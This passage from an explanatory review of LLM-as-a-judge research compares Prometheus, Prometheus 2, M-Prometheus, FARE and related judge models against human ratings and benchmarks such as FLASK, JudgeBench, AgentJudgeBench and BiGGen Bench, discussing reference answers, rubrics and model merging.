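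The training data also mattered. Kim and colleagues trained a Llama-2-Chat 13B on FLASK's 12 general skill rubrics for comparison. It beat Prometheus on FLASK by 0.517 to 0.467, was nearly as good on MT Bench, at 0.417, and was clearly worse on Vicuna Bench, at 0.307. They conclude that a judge needed for only one task may be best trained on data from that task. A thousand varied rubrics are more useful when the user's rubric is not known in advance.

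The results also suggest that the 45 items in the human study were unusually favourable to Prometheus. If Prometheus and GPT-4 both correlate strongly with the same human scores, they must also correlate with each other. With correlations of 0.897 and 0.882, the lowest possible value is:

0.897 × 0.882 − √((1 − 0.897²) × (1 − 0.882²)) = 0.791 − 0.208 = 0.58

The correlation between the judges would fall to this minimum only if they erred in opposite directions as much as possible. If their errors were unrelated, it would be 0.79. But it was only about 0.47 on the full sets of 80 questions in Vicuna Bench and 80 in MT Bench. The smaller sample left out maths and coding and added items from Feedback Bench, both of which would have made it easier.

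A judge that agrees with GPT-4 may still disagree with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared several automatic judges on seven datasets with ordered scores. On all seven, the judges agreed more with one another than with the datasets' labels. Errors in the labels could produce this pattern, as could a shared tendency to score too high or too low.

### Human preferences

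Kim and colleagues also used two collections of human preferences to test whether Prometheus scored the response people preferred above the alternative. Prometheus scored each response separately, without a reference answer. The first collection, HHH Alignment, is a set of 221 pairs from Anthropic that covers helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. When a pair tied, the team reran it until one response won. The second collection, human votes on MT Bench answers, allowed ties.

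| Judge | HHH Alignment | MT Bench human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.00% | 34.26% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 73.76% | 52.34% |
| Prometheus 13B | 79.19% | 57.72% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.73% | 57.12% |
| GPT-4 | 88.69% | 63.87% |

Prometheus did about as well as GPT-3.5 here and much worse than GPT-4. On HHH Alignment, it judged only one more pair correctly than GPT-3.5 (175 compared with 174). Prometheus and GPT-3.5 had been far apart in the 45-item study.

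The task was less suited to Prometheus, which had learned to grade with a reference answer and a specific rubric but here had to judge general preference without the reference. Kim and colleagues didn't present the test as a fair comparison with models trained to rank. Still, it suggests that Prometheus's close match with people depends on the conditions of the human study. The Prometheus 2 paper also reports a lower correlation with human scores on FLASK.

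### Training without the rubric, feedback or reference answer

To find out what each part of the method contributed, Kim and colleagues ran an ablation, training further versions of the 7-billion-parameter model with one part of the method left out of each. One version had no score rubric, another had no reference answer, and a third learned to give a score without writing feedback. The figures are again Pearson correlations with GPT-4's scores, or with its targets on Feedback Bench.

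| Version of Prometheus 7B | Feedback Bench, training rubrics | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without score rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Without reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the reference answer reduced performance the most on all three tests. Feedback Bench may exaggerate the effect, because GPT-4 saw the reference answer when it wrote each response, so a judge that also sees it can look for what GPT-4 changed. Ordinary responses aren't written from the reference answer, and on Vicuna Bench the loss was about half as large (0.108, compared with 0.221 on Feedback Bench).

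With rubrics from the training data, the loss from removing the rubric was 0.023, probably because the model had trained on 20 instructions for each rubric and could often guess what the missing one contained. The loss rose to 0.102 with new rubrics and was the same on Vicuna Bench, where it was almost as large as the loss from removing the reference answer.

The version without feedback lost 0.174 on Feedback Bench with new rubrics but only 0.044 on Vicuna Bench. The experiment doesn't show why feedback helps. Writing a critique may lead the model to a better score, or GPT-4's critiques may give it more to learn from during training than a single-digit score per example.

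The Vicuna Bench figures are uncertain because the benchmark had only 80 questions. The same calculation as before gives an interval of about 0.26 to 0.61 for the full model's 0.457, which includes every other figure in the column. The order of importance is much clearer on Feedback Bench, which had 1,000 items with new rubrics.

The ablation also compares separately trained models, so it doesn't show what happens when a user leaves the rubric or reference answer out of a prompt for an existing judge. And because GPT-4 provided the scores, the ablation shows which parts helped a small model imitate GPT-4, so a part that made Prometheus repeat GPT-4's mistakes would look useful.

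Ye and colleagues avoided both problems in their FLASK experiment by removing parts only from GPT-4's prompt and comparing its scores with people's. They too found that the reference answer mattered most. But in both experiments the reference answers were mostly sound, or at least nobody checked them for errors.

### Later tests of reference answers

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how a judge performs with a good reference answer, a bad one or none. They used 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT Bench and 160 new questions on business and finance, each of which took about an hour to write. Six models answered the questions. Three analysts with finance degrees marked every answer right or wrong, with a correct solution for reference, and the team dropped the 13% of cases without a clear verdict.

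Five of the six models then judged the same answers. Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The table gives kappa for the most revealing cases, the questions that the judge got wrong when it answered them itself. The figures come from the 2026 revision of the paper. In the middle column, the judge used its own answer as the reference.

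| Judge | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a correct reference, the judges' performance on these questions was close to chance. A reference made much less difference on questions they could answer, where GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.46 without a reference to 0.59 with a human-written one. An average over all questions can therefore hide the problem if the judge can answer most of them. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so it could not be trusted to grade the other 32% without a reference.

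This also limits Zheng and colleagues' remedy of having the judge write its own reference, which worked in their trial because GPT-4 could solve the problems. A judge that can't solve a problem will compare responses with a wrong answer. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues at Salesforce avoided self-written references for this reason when they built the judge models described in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025). They add that writing a reference turns the fairly easy task of evaluating an answer into the harder task of producing one.

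A model can write the reference answers, but a person has to check them. When Krumdick and colleagues used GPT-4o's answers as references and kept only those that people had judged correct, most of the advantage of human-written references disappeared. As a judge, Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written references agreed with the analysts more closely than the much stronger GPT-4o did with model-written ones.

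Wrong references led judges to reject correct answers. In some cases the judge detected the error and overruled the reference, but a slightly wrong reference could still be worse than none. An unrelated reference did not have this effect, presumably because the judge could identify it as irrelevant.

Such errors were common in MT Bench, a widely used benchmark. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of its references, all written by GPT-4, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference contains a sign error and gives the area as 0, with all three points on a line. The correct area is 3, so a judge that relied on the reference would mark every correct answer wrong.

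Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write new reference answers for MT Bench, with their own rubrics in the prompt, so these errors may not have carried over. But their test could not have revealed similar errors, because Prometheus and GPT-4 were given the same reference answer. An error that skewed both models' scores in the same way would have raised their agreement.

Stronger models still need a reference answer. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells. Many of the questions ask for a statistic, such as a median, across a large number of published papers. With the correct answers in the prompt, Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, gave the right verdict 99.4% of the time. The small open model Qwen3-8B was right 85.0% of the time. It accepted 17.0% of the wrong answers,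 so it estimated the tested systems' accuracy at 32.5%, while Claude Opus 5.5 estimated it at 20.1%.

Without the correct answers, the judges' verdicts became so unreliable that the differences between models hardly mattered. Giving them eight passages from the scientific literature instead did not solve the problem, because eight passages cannot establish a median over hundreds of papers. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) also found that judges can be too lenient when they have nothing to check a response against, in experiments covering three languages.

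A correct reference helps only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this by replacing the correct name in a reference with a wrong one and changing some of the candidate answers to match. Scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training, even though its instructions called for accepting answers that matched the reference. The same could happen with a correct reference if the facts have changed since the judge's training, for example when a country has a new president.

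Most of these later tests concern questions with one right answer, where a reference can show whether a response is correct. A reference is less informative when many responses would be acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) asked judges to find unsupported statements in summaries of articles. A judge that saw a good reference summary but not the article scored 0.552, slightly worse than the 0.565 of a judge that saw neither. A reference summary leaves out most of the article, so the judge reported accurate sentences as unsupported because the reference didn't mention them.

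Adding the article raised the score only to about 0.62, because the judge still seemed to rely mainly on the reference. It wrongly flagged 70% of the accurate sentences, 39 percentage points more than a judge given only the article. GPT-4 and Prometheus made the same mistake on a smaller scale in the Prometheus paper's example about local shops and chain stores.

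## Prometheus 2 and later open judge models

The first Prometheus could score only one response at a time, and its scores often differed from GPT-4's on ordinary chatbot answers. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, May 2024) aimed to fix both problems. It introduced two open judges that can do both direct assessment and pairwise ranking with a user's own criterion. They are built from Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, two general chat models from Mistral AI. Mixtral has several times as many parameters but uses only some of them for each token.

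The Prometheus 2 judges agreed with people more closely than the first Prometheus did, but less closely than GPT-4 did. Other researchers' tests were less favourable, and newer general models soon outperformed Prometheus 2 on many tasks.

### Turning scores into comparisons

Kim and colleagues made their pairwise training data, the Preference Collection, from the Feedback Collection, which has 20,000 instructions with five responses each, one for each score from 1 to 5. Pairing the five responses gives 10 pairs per instruction, or 200,000 in total. The response with the higher score counts as the winner. Response A wins in half of the pairs and response B in the other half, so a model cannot do well by favouring one position.

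GPT-4 then wrote new feedback for each pair. Its prompt included the winner and instructions to explain the verdict by comparing the two responses directly, stating the verdict only at the end. GPT-4 could see the reference answer but was not allowed to mention it.

Five annotators with a background in language technology checked 200 of these explanations and found that 99.5% fitted the verdict and 98.5% fitted the criterion. 88% of the time, they preferred the new feedback to the two old critiques joined together. But they did not check whether the right response had won. The scores GPT-4 was aiming for when it wrote the responses determine the winner, and GPT-4 sometimes missed those scores. The risk of a wrong winner is greatest when the two target scores are one point apart, as they are in four of every ten pairs.

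The pairwise prompt for Prometheus 2 contains the criterion but no level descriptions, so its pairwise test results provide little evidence about whether level descriptions help.

### Merging two judges into one

The obvious way to teach a model both formats is to train it on both datasets together. Kim and colleagues instead trained one copy of the base model on direct assessment and another on pairwise ranking, then combined the parameters of the two copies. The simplest method is linear merging:

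θ_final = α × θ_d + (1 − α) × θ_p

Here θ_d and θ_p are the parameters of the direct-assessment and pairwise models, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a parameter that is 0.20 in one model and 0.30 in the other becomes 0.25. This can work because both models start from the same base model, so each parameter is likely to have a similar role in both.

For the released models, the team used a variant called DARE-Linear, which works on the changes that fine-tuning made to the base model:

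1. Subtract the base model's parameters from each fine-tuned model's parameters to get two sets of changes.
2. Set a random share p of the changes in each set to zero.
3. Divide the remaining changes by 1 − p to make up for the loss. If p is 0.5, half of the changes disappear and the others double.
4. Add a weighted average of the two sets to the base model.

The idea is that many of the changes are redundant, and removing them leaves fewer places where the two models conflict. DARE-Linear was only slightly better than plain linear merging. For the 7B model, its average correlation on four direct-assessment tests was 0.660, compared with 0.652 for linear merging. One list of settings in the paper gives plain linear merging for this model, but the main results match the DARE-Linear run.

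The next table compares the training methods. The direct-assessment figures are average Pearson correlations with GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench, MT Bench and FLASK. The pairwise figures show how often the judge chose the response people preferred, averaged over three datasets and excluding ties.

| Training method | 7B, direct | 7B, pairwise | 8x7B, direct | 8x7B, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
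| None (prompt only) | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Direct assessment only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Pairwise ranking only | – | 72.6% | – | 75.4% |
| Both formats together | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Separate models, merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Compared with training on direct assessment alone, training on both formats together made direct assessment worse, while merging made it better. Merging clearly improved pairwise ranking for the 8x7B model but hardly changed it for the 7B model.

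The 0.624 average is probably a little too high. It includes a FLASK correlation of 0.659, but the paper's main results give 0.617 for the 7B model and 0.659 for the 8x7B model, so someone may have copied the larger model's figure by mistake. With 0.617, the average falls to 0.610, which is still the highest in the column.

Averaging several models often improves predictions because their random errors partly cancel out. To test whether this explained the benefit of merging, Kim and colleagues trained two 7B models on the same format with different random seeds and merged them. Merging two direct-assessment models gave an average correlation of 0.517, lower than the 0.539 for a single model. Merging two pairwise models gave 72.2% agreement with people, compared with 72.6% for a single model. The improvement therefore depended on combining different formats.

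Extra training data cannot be the whole explanation either, since the jointly trained model also saw both datasets. The researchers' best guess is that the two tasks are similar enough to share one set of parameters but different enough to interfere with each other during joint training. They say they cannot fully explain the result.

### Agreement with people on FLASK

FLASK provides human scores for about 2,000 judgments of chatbot answers, based on 12 general skill rubrics. The table gives each judge's Pearson correlation with those scores, with and without a reference answer in the prompt.

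| Judge | With reference answer | Without reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untrained as a judge | 0.377 | 0.331 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, untrained as a judge | 0.420 | 0.377 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.449 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.450 | 0.354 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 0.425 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 | 0.411 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.573 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.679 | 0.616 |

With a reference answer, Prometheus 2 came close to Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and nearly halved the gap between the first Prometheus and GPT-4. The difference between the two sizes of Prometheus 2 is too small to matter, because a correlation of 0.555 would be uncertain by about 0.03 in either direction even if the 2,000 judgments were independent.

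The first Prometheus correlated much less with human scores in these results than in its own paper, at 0.449 on FLASK compared with 0.897 in the 45-item study. GPT-4's correlation fell much less, from 0.882 to 0.679. GPT-3.5 was far behind Prometheus in the 45-item study but level with it on FLASK.

The small study's mix of items favoured Prometheus, and disagreement among human raters probably lowers every judge's figure on FLASK. But FLASK uses ordinary chatbot answers, so its figures of 0.449 for the first Prometheus and about 0.55 for its successor are more realistic for grading such answers with a general rubric.

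Much of the benefit of training Prometheus 2 depended on the reference answer. The 8x7B judge's correlation was 0.135 higher than the original Mixtral's with a reference, but only 0.034 higher without one. For the 7B model, the gain fell from 0.168 to 0.094. (The figures without a reference for Mistral, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 may be rank correlations, since the paper's matching figures with a reference are.) Kim and colleagues suggest that training with reference answers taught the model to base its judgments on them.

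Prometheus 2 was also less consistent than GPT-4. The team ran each judge three times on the same responses at a temperature of 1.0 and measured how well the scores agreed. On FLASK, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 for the 7B model, 0.79 for the 8x7B model and 0.84 for GPT-4. The original Mistral scored 0.59, almost the same as the 7B judge. The team averaged its direct-assessment results over three runs, so a user who runs the judge only once may get somewhat worse results.

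In pairwise ranking, the benefit of training varied by dataset. The 8x7B judge agreed with people on 85.5% of HHH Alignment pairs, compared with 77.4% for the original Mixtral and 91.0% for GPT-4. On the human votes for MT Bench answers, the judge and the original Mixtral were almost equal, at 72.0% and 71.4%, while GPT-4 reached 79.9%.

### Unfamiliar formats and criteria

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Prometheus 2 can only score a response from 1 to 5 or choose the better of two responses. Someone who wants a scale from 1 to 10, a ranking of five responses or a checklist needs a different judge. A strong general model can usually follow a description of a new format, but an open model trained on one or two formats loses some of that flexibility.

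Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, found the same weakness in four earlier open judges, including the first Prometheus. Each judge did well on its own test set but usually much worse on the others'. Prometheus 13B again beat GPT-4 on the Prometheus test set, but on the test set for PandaLM, another judge, it chose the right verdict in only 45% of cases, compared with 76% for GPT-4. The PandaLM task was to compare two responses, so the researchers had Prometheus score each one separately and then compared the scores. When they asked it to choose between the responses directly, the figure fell to 29%.

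Changing the criterion had little effect, which is a more serious problem for a rubric judge. Huang and colleagues tested Prometheus 7B on factual errors and toxic language, first with its original prompt and then with one adapted to the task. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

| Task | Prometheus 7B, original prompt | Prometheus 7B, adapted prompt | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors in answers | 48.9% | 47.9% | 72.5% |
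| Factual errors in summaries | 46.6% | 44.5% | 72.0% |
| Factual errors in dialogue | 53.4% | 51.0% | 84.5% |
| Toxic language | 81.2% | 77.1% | 94.5% |

The adapted prompt made Prometheus slightly worse on all four tasks. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model had lost its general ability to understand instructions. However, the test was not ideal for Prometheus, because the tasks required yes-or-no answers and the researchers had to find a suitable cut-off to convert its scores. They also changed the prompt only minimally, so a full set of level descriptions might have had more effect.

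They then trained a much simpler language model, DeBERTa, on the same data to output only a score, with no feedback. DeBERTa is about a twentieth the size of a 7B judge. On the Prometheus test set with new rubrics, its scores had a correlation of 0.813 with the target scores, compared with 0.815 for a 7B model that they trained to write its judgments in the usual way. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.954 with each other, but only about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

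Huang and colleagues argue from this that fine-tuning turns a judge into a classifier for its training task. The result also suggests that a high score on the Prometheus test set doesn't require a strong language model or written feedback.

Prometheus 7B was also weak at judging polished but wrong answers. LLMBar tests whether judges notice when a response hasn't followed its instructions, and in its adversarial pairs the worse response is often longer or more fluent. Prometheus 7B identified the better response in 17 to 33% of these pairs, compared with 64 to 77% for GPT-4. Some of these misses may be ties, since Prometheus often gives two responses the same whole-number score.

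Huang and colleagues still found a use for trained judges by combining them with GPT-4. They measured how confident two of the other judges were in each case and sent the half with the lowest confidence to GPT-4. For one judge, JudgeLM, this raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% that GPT-4 reached on its own.

### Prometheus 2 on hard questions

*JudgeBench* tested Prometheus 2 in October 2024 on 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions about general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one right and one wrong. The test is hard because the two answers are similar in style and length. The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its two verdicts conflict.

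| Judge | Share of pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 34.9% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 40.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% |

A judge that guessed independently in each order would be right in both only 25% of the time, which is the baseline Xu and colleagues use. By that standard, the Prometheus 2 models were better than chance but still weak. *JudgeBench* instead uses 50% as the score for guessing, which would put both models below chance. The 7B model's verdicts were inconsistent on 52% of pairs, and 73 of its 700 outputs contained no usable verdict.

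Llama 3.1 8B, a general open model that Meta released two months after Prometheus 2, did slightly better than the much larger Prometheus 2 8x7B. The comparison isn't quite equal, because Prometheus 2 judged factual validity with its own prompt, whereas the Llama models were prompted to answer the question before comparing the responses. Prometheus 2 also had no reference answer, the condition in which its training had helped least on FLASK.

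Even so, training had clearly improved on the base model. *JudgeBench* reports scores of about 7% for Mistral 7B without judge training, using two general prompts. With one prompt the model chose response A in 624 of 700 cases, and with the other it declared a tie in 618. The model tested was version 0.1, while Prometheus 2 started from version 0.2, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap in scores.

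Further training on more rubrics did not help here. A version of the 8x7B judge trained further on BiGGen Bench, which has a separate rubric for each question, scored 39.4%. It also failed to give a usable verdict 246 times, with outputs such as "10/10" and "Neither A nor B".

### Successors in other languages

In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) extended the method beyond English. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet use the thousand rubrics from the Feedback Collection to write instructions and responses in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, with feedback in English. Only half of the new instructions had a reference answer, so the judges also learned to grade without one. The team also added 80,000 examples of translations scored from 1 to 5. They trained judges with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of general-purpose open models.

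The clearest comparison with people uses translations of literary books between English, German and Chinese. The judges scored each translation without a reference translation, and the team compared the resulting rankings with student annotators' rankings. The first row of the table gives Kendall's tau for this test. The other rows give accuracy at choosing the better of two responses, in English for RewardBench and in many languages for the other two benchmarks.

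| Test | Prometheus 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | M-Prometheus 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | M-Prometheus 14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary translation | 0.125 | 0.177 | 0.435 | 0.311 | 0.479 | 0.394 |
| RewardBench | 72.1% | 78.2% | 76.8% | 82.4% | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| M-RewardBench | 67.3% | 78.0% | 77.5% | 80.8% | 79.5% | 85.8% |
| MM-Eval | 60.9% | 66.1% | 69.7% | 68.2% | 77.3% | 71.9% |

Both M-Prometheus models in the table beat GPT-4o on literary translation. The translation examples in their training data appear to be the main reason. Adding them to a 7B judge's training data raised its tau from 0.284 to 0.422. This fits the first Prometheus paper's finding that data from the target task can be more useful than a varied set of rubrics.

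On RewardBench and M-RewardBench, the 7B and 14B judges did slightly worse than the general models they came from. This pattern did not hold on MM-Eval, partly because it tests skills specific to multilingual text, such as noticing when an answer mixes languages by mistake.

Qwen2.5 7B, with no training as a judge, also beat Prometheus 2 7B on all four tests, less than a year after Prometheus 2 appeared. When Pombal and colleagues changed a trained judge's base model from Mistral 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 70.8% to 77.7%, still slightly below Qwen2.5 7B without judge training. On general English preferences, a better base model mattered more than judge training.

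The trained judges did have an advantage at picking the best of many answers. A small Qwen model wrote 30 answers to each question in French, Chinese or Hindi. Each judge scored them one at a time, and the team kept the highest-scoring answer. Llama 3.3 70B then compared the chosen answers with reference answers from a much larger Qwen model. The team turned the results into ratings to estimate how often the chosen answers would beat the small model's ordinary output. The estimate was 66.4% with M-Prometheus 7B as the judge and 62.6% with Prometheus 2 7B. With untrained Qwen2.5 7B it was 55.9%, not far above the 50% expected if the judge made no difference.

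Prometheus 2 beat a newer general model at direct assessment in this test, although it had lost to the same model at choosing between two responses. This may be because models not trained as judges give many responses the same score, and the team broke ties at random. The test doesn't show how much people would have liked the chosen answers, because a model made the comparisons.

### Larger training sets

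Later teams trained open judges on far more data and a wider range of tasks. One such judge is Selene Mini, a general-purpose evaluator with 8 billion parameters that the company Atla released in 2025. But in Xu and colleagues' tests, it scored 21.1% on *JudgeBench*, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

In October 2025, Xu and colleagues released Foundational Automatic Reasoning Evaluators (FARE), judge models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. They trained the models on 2.5 million examples, 25 times as many as in the Feedback Collection. The examples cover five tasks, including pairwise ranking, scoring a single response and finding the first mistake in a chain of reasoning. The team wrote an evaluation rubric for each existing source dataset, following the original annotators' instructions where it could find them.

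FARE was also trained differently from Prometheus, using its own critiques rather than ones GPT-4 had written to justify a known score. For each example, the model wrote four critiques with verdicts, and the team kept one whose verdict was correct or discarded the example if there were none. The team trained the model on the critiques it kept, then repeated the process with the updated model and new examples. This trains the judge to reach a verdict it has not seen in advance, though a critique with faulty reasoning can still be kept if its verdict happens to be right.

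The larger FARE judge started from gpt-oss-20B, a general open model from OpenAI, so comparing the first two columns of the next table shows the effect of training.

| Test | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JudgeBench*: choosing the correct answer | 59.4 | 64.3 | 70.3 | 84.9 |
| RM-Bench: resisting the influence of style | 89.9 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| When2Call: judging the use of tools | 61.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 75.8 |
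| ProcessBench: finding errors in maths steps | 73.9 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| VerifyBench-Hard: checking against a reference | 83.6 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 90.5 |

Training improved the 20B model on all five tests, and most on tool use and maths steps, for which the team had collected specialised data. But gpt-oss-120B, a larger general model with no extra training as a judge, did better on three of the five. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was more than 20 points ahead on *JudgeBench*.

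These tests have objectively correct answers, so they do not measure agreement with human scores on qualities such as tone or clarity. They also do not test whether a judge follows a new rubric that changes what counts as a good response. A judge could do well on all five by being good at spotting mistakes.

### A 2026 test with the same four criteria

*AgentJudgeBench*, from August 2026, compares Prometheus 2 with general models more directly, because all the judges graded the same four qualities. The task is unusual for a judge of prose. An AI agent receives a request and a list of software tools, then plans how to use them. The judge checks whether the agent chose the right tools, gave them the right kinds of input, put them in the right order and covered the whole request.

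A program calculates the correct scores by comparing each plan with a known solution. For each quality, agreement is 100% minus the gap between the judge's score and the program's, both on a scale from 0 to 100%. Prometheus 2's agreement ranged from 57% to 69%, depending on the difficulty of the request and which model wrote the plan. Agreement for the six general judges, which included open models such as gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, ranged from 69% to 97%.

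Prometheus 2's agreement with the other judges was also barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.01 and 0.07. The general judges' kappas with one another were between 0.23 and 0.61. Prometheus 2 is unlikely to have detected something the other judges missed, because its agreement with the program was also low.

Showing Prometheus 2 the correct solution made it slightly worse in all 15 combinations of difficulty and plan-writing model, by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points. On FLASK, a reference answer had been its main advantage. The solutions in *AgentJudgeBench* are lists of tool calls, unlike the prose references in Prometheus 2's training data, so the model may not have been able to use them. Two of the general judges, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did worse on average with the solution, because they penalised plans that reached the same result in a different order.

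To check the program, a person graded 120 difficult cases and agreed with it on 92.7% of the individual scores. The ranking of the judges changed somewhat when it was based on the human scores. QwQ-32B dropped from first place to fourth, and gpt-oss-120B agreed most closely with the person. The exact order is uncertain because there was only one annotator, but an open general model ranked above the commercial ones.

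The general judges still benefited from a rubric in some cases. When Qwen3-32B had the correct solution, replacing a free-form prompt with separate instructions for each of the four qualities raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. In a second test, with QwQ-32B grading a weaker agent, the rubric prompt was 3.9 points better on easy requests, 2.4 points better on medium ones, and 0.8 points worse on hard ones.

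## BiGGen Bench: a separate rubric for every question

FLASK and *AgentJudgeBench* use the same few rubrics for many questions, so their level descriptions have to be general. BiGGen Bench, which the Prometheus team first released in June 2024, has a separate rubric for each of its 765 questions. *The BIGGEN BENCH* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) also reports about 3,200 human ratings of models' answers, which other researchers have since used to study judges. Judges' scores agreed more closely with these ratings when the judges had the question's own rubric instead of a general one, though the benefit varied greatly with the kind of question.

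### How the team built it

The benchmark covers nine capabilities: instruction following, grounding (keeping to the rules and material in the prompt), reasoning, planning, refinement (improving a response after feedback), safety, theory of mind (working out what someone else believes or feels), tool use, and multilingual ability. It divides these into 77 tasks with about ten questions each. For example, one safety task is to keep a secret, and one theory-of-mind task is to explain a faux pas.

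Each question comes with a reference answer and a rubric, which the judge receives in the Prometheus template. Kim and colleagues chose direct assessment over pairwise ranking because it lets them add a new model without comparing it with all the earlier ones.

Eighteen of the paper's authors and ten native speakers of languages such as Korean, Bengali and Arabic wrote 385 of the initial 770 questions and their rubrics. GPT-4 drafted the rest, using the handwritten ones as examples. To keep the new questions varied, the team had GPT-4 write five candidates at a time and kept the one with the lowest similarity score. Two authors who had not written a question then checked it, along with its reference answer and rubric. They revised it if one of them objected and dropped it if both did, which removed only five questions.

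### A maths question and its rubric

In one of the reasoning questions, the model must find the product xyz of three positive integers that satisfy x² + y² + z² = 560. The criterion is whether the model substitutes the variables several times in its working to reduce 560.

The solution uses remainders after division by 4. The square of an even number is a multiple of 4, and the square of an odd number is one more than a multiple of 4. Since 560 is a multiple of 4, none of the three numbers can be odd. Writing them as 2a, 2b and 2c and dividing by 4 gives a² + b² + c² = 140. This is also a multiple of 4, so the same step works again and leaves 35. The only way to write 35 as the sum of three squares is 1 + 9 + 25, so the original numbers are 4, 12 and 20, and their product is 960.

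The question and criterion are real, but the level descriptions in the middle column below are invented to fit them. The right-hand column summarises FLASK's general rubric for logical robustness.

| Score | Rubric for this question (invented levels) | FLASK's general rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No substitution, only guesses or trial and error | Completely incoherent logic |
| 2 | Notices that the numbers must be even but does not use this | Major inconsistencies or errors |
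| 3 | Substitutes once and reaches 140, then guesses | Some errors, none of them significant |
| 4 | Substitutes twice and reaches 35, then makes a slip | Sound, but misses some edge cases |
| 5 | Substitutes twice and correctly reaches 960 | Flawless, with all edge cases covered |

Suppose a response arrives at 16 + 144 + 400 by trying combinations of squares. The answer is right, so a judge that rates helpfulness might give it a 5. But the response doesn't show that no other combination works, so it gets a 1 under the specific rubric. A judge with the general rubric would have to notice that gap itself and decide how serious it is.

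A rubric written around one method can also be too narrow, and may penalise a good response that its author did not foresee. A solver who writes the numbers as 4a, 4b and 4c gets from 560 to 35 in one step, which is just as good but is not "several" substitutions. A complete search of all the combinations would also be a valid proof.

Other criteria carry less of this risk. In another question, someone who wears size 230 sneakers asks whether size 230 dress shoes will fit. The criterion requires the response to explain that sizes differ by brand and style. Assuming that the same size will fit is the mistake most worth checking for, since a friendly and fluent response might just agree with the user.

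### The human ratings

Crowdworkers scored 2,780 responses to the 695 questions outside the multilingual part. The responses came from four models: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. The native speakers scored another 420 responses to the multilingual questions.

To qualify, the crowdworkers had to take a test and give scores that had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.6 with GPT-4's. Of 102 recruits, 27 went on to the main study. The researchers wanted to exclude people who give nearly everything a 3, and none of 1,000 simulated raters who did this passed. But the test would also have excluded careful raters who disagreed with GPT-4. The remaining raters probably agreed with GPT-4 more than most people would, which favours GPT-4 and any judge trained on its scores.

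The table gives each judge's Pearson correlation with the human ratings, averaged over the nine capabilities, and its best and worst capability.

| Judge | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.471 | 0.607 (planning) | 0.371 (theory of mind) |
| Prometheus 2 BGB 8x7B | 0.577 | 0.691 (safety) | 0.441 (theory of mind, tool use) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.578 | 0.694 (grounding) | 0.446 (tool use) |
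| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 0.597 | 0.683 (grounding) | 0.420 (theory of mind) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 version | 0.623 | 0.718 (grounding) | 0.478 (theory of mind) |
| Majority vote of all five | 0.627 | 0.715 (grounding) | 0.497 (theory of mind) |

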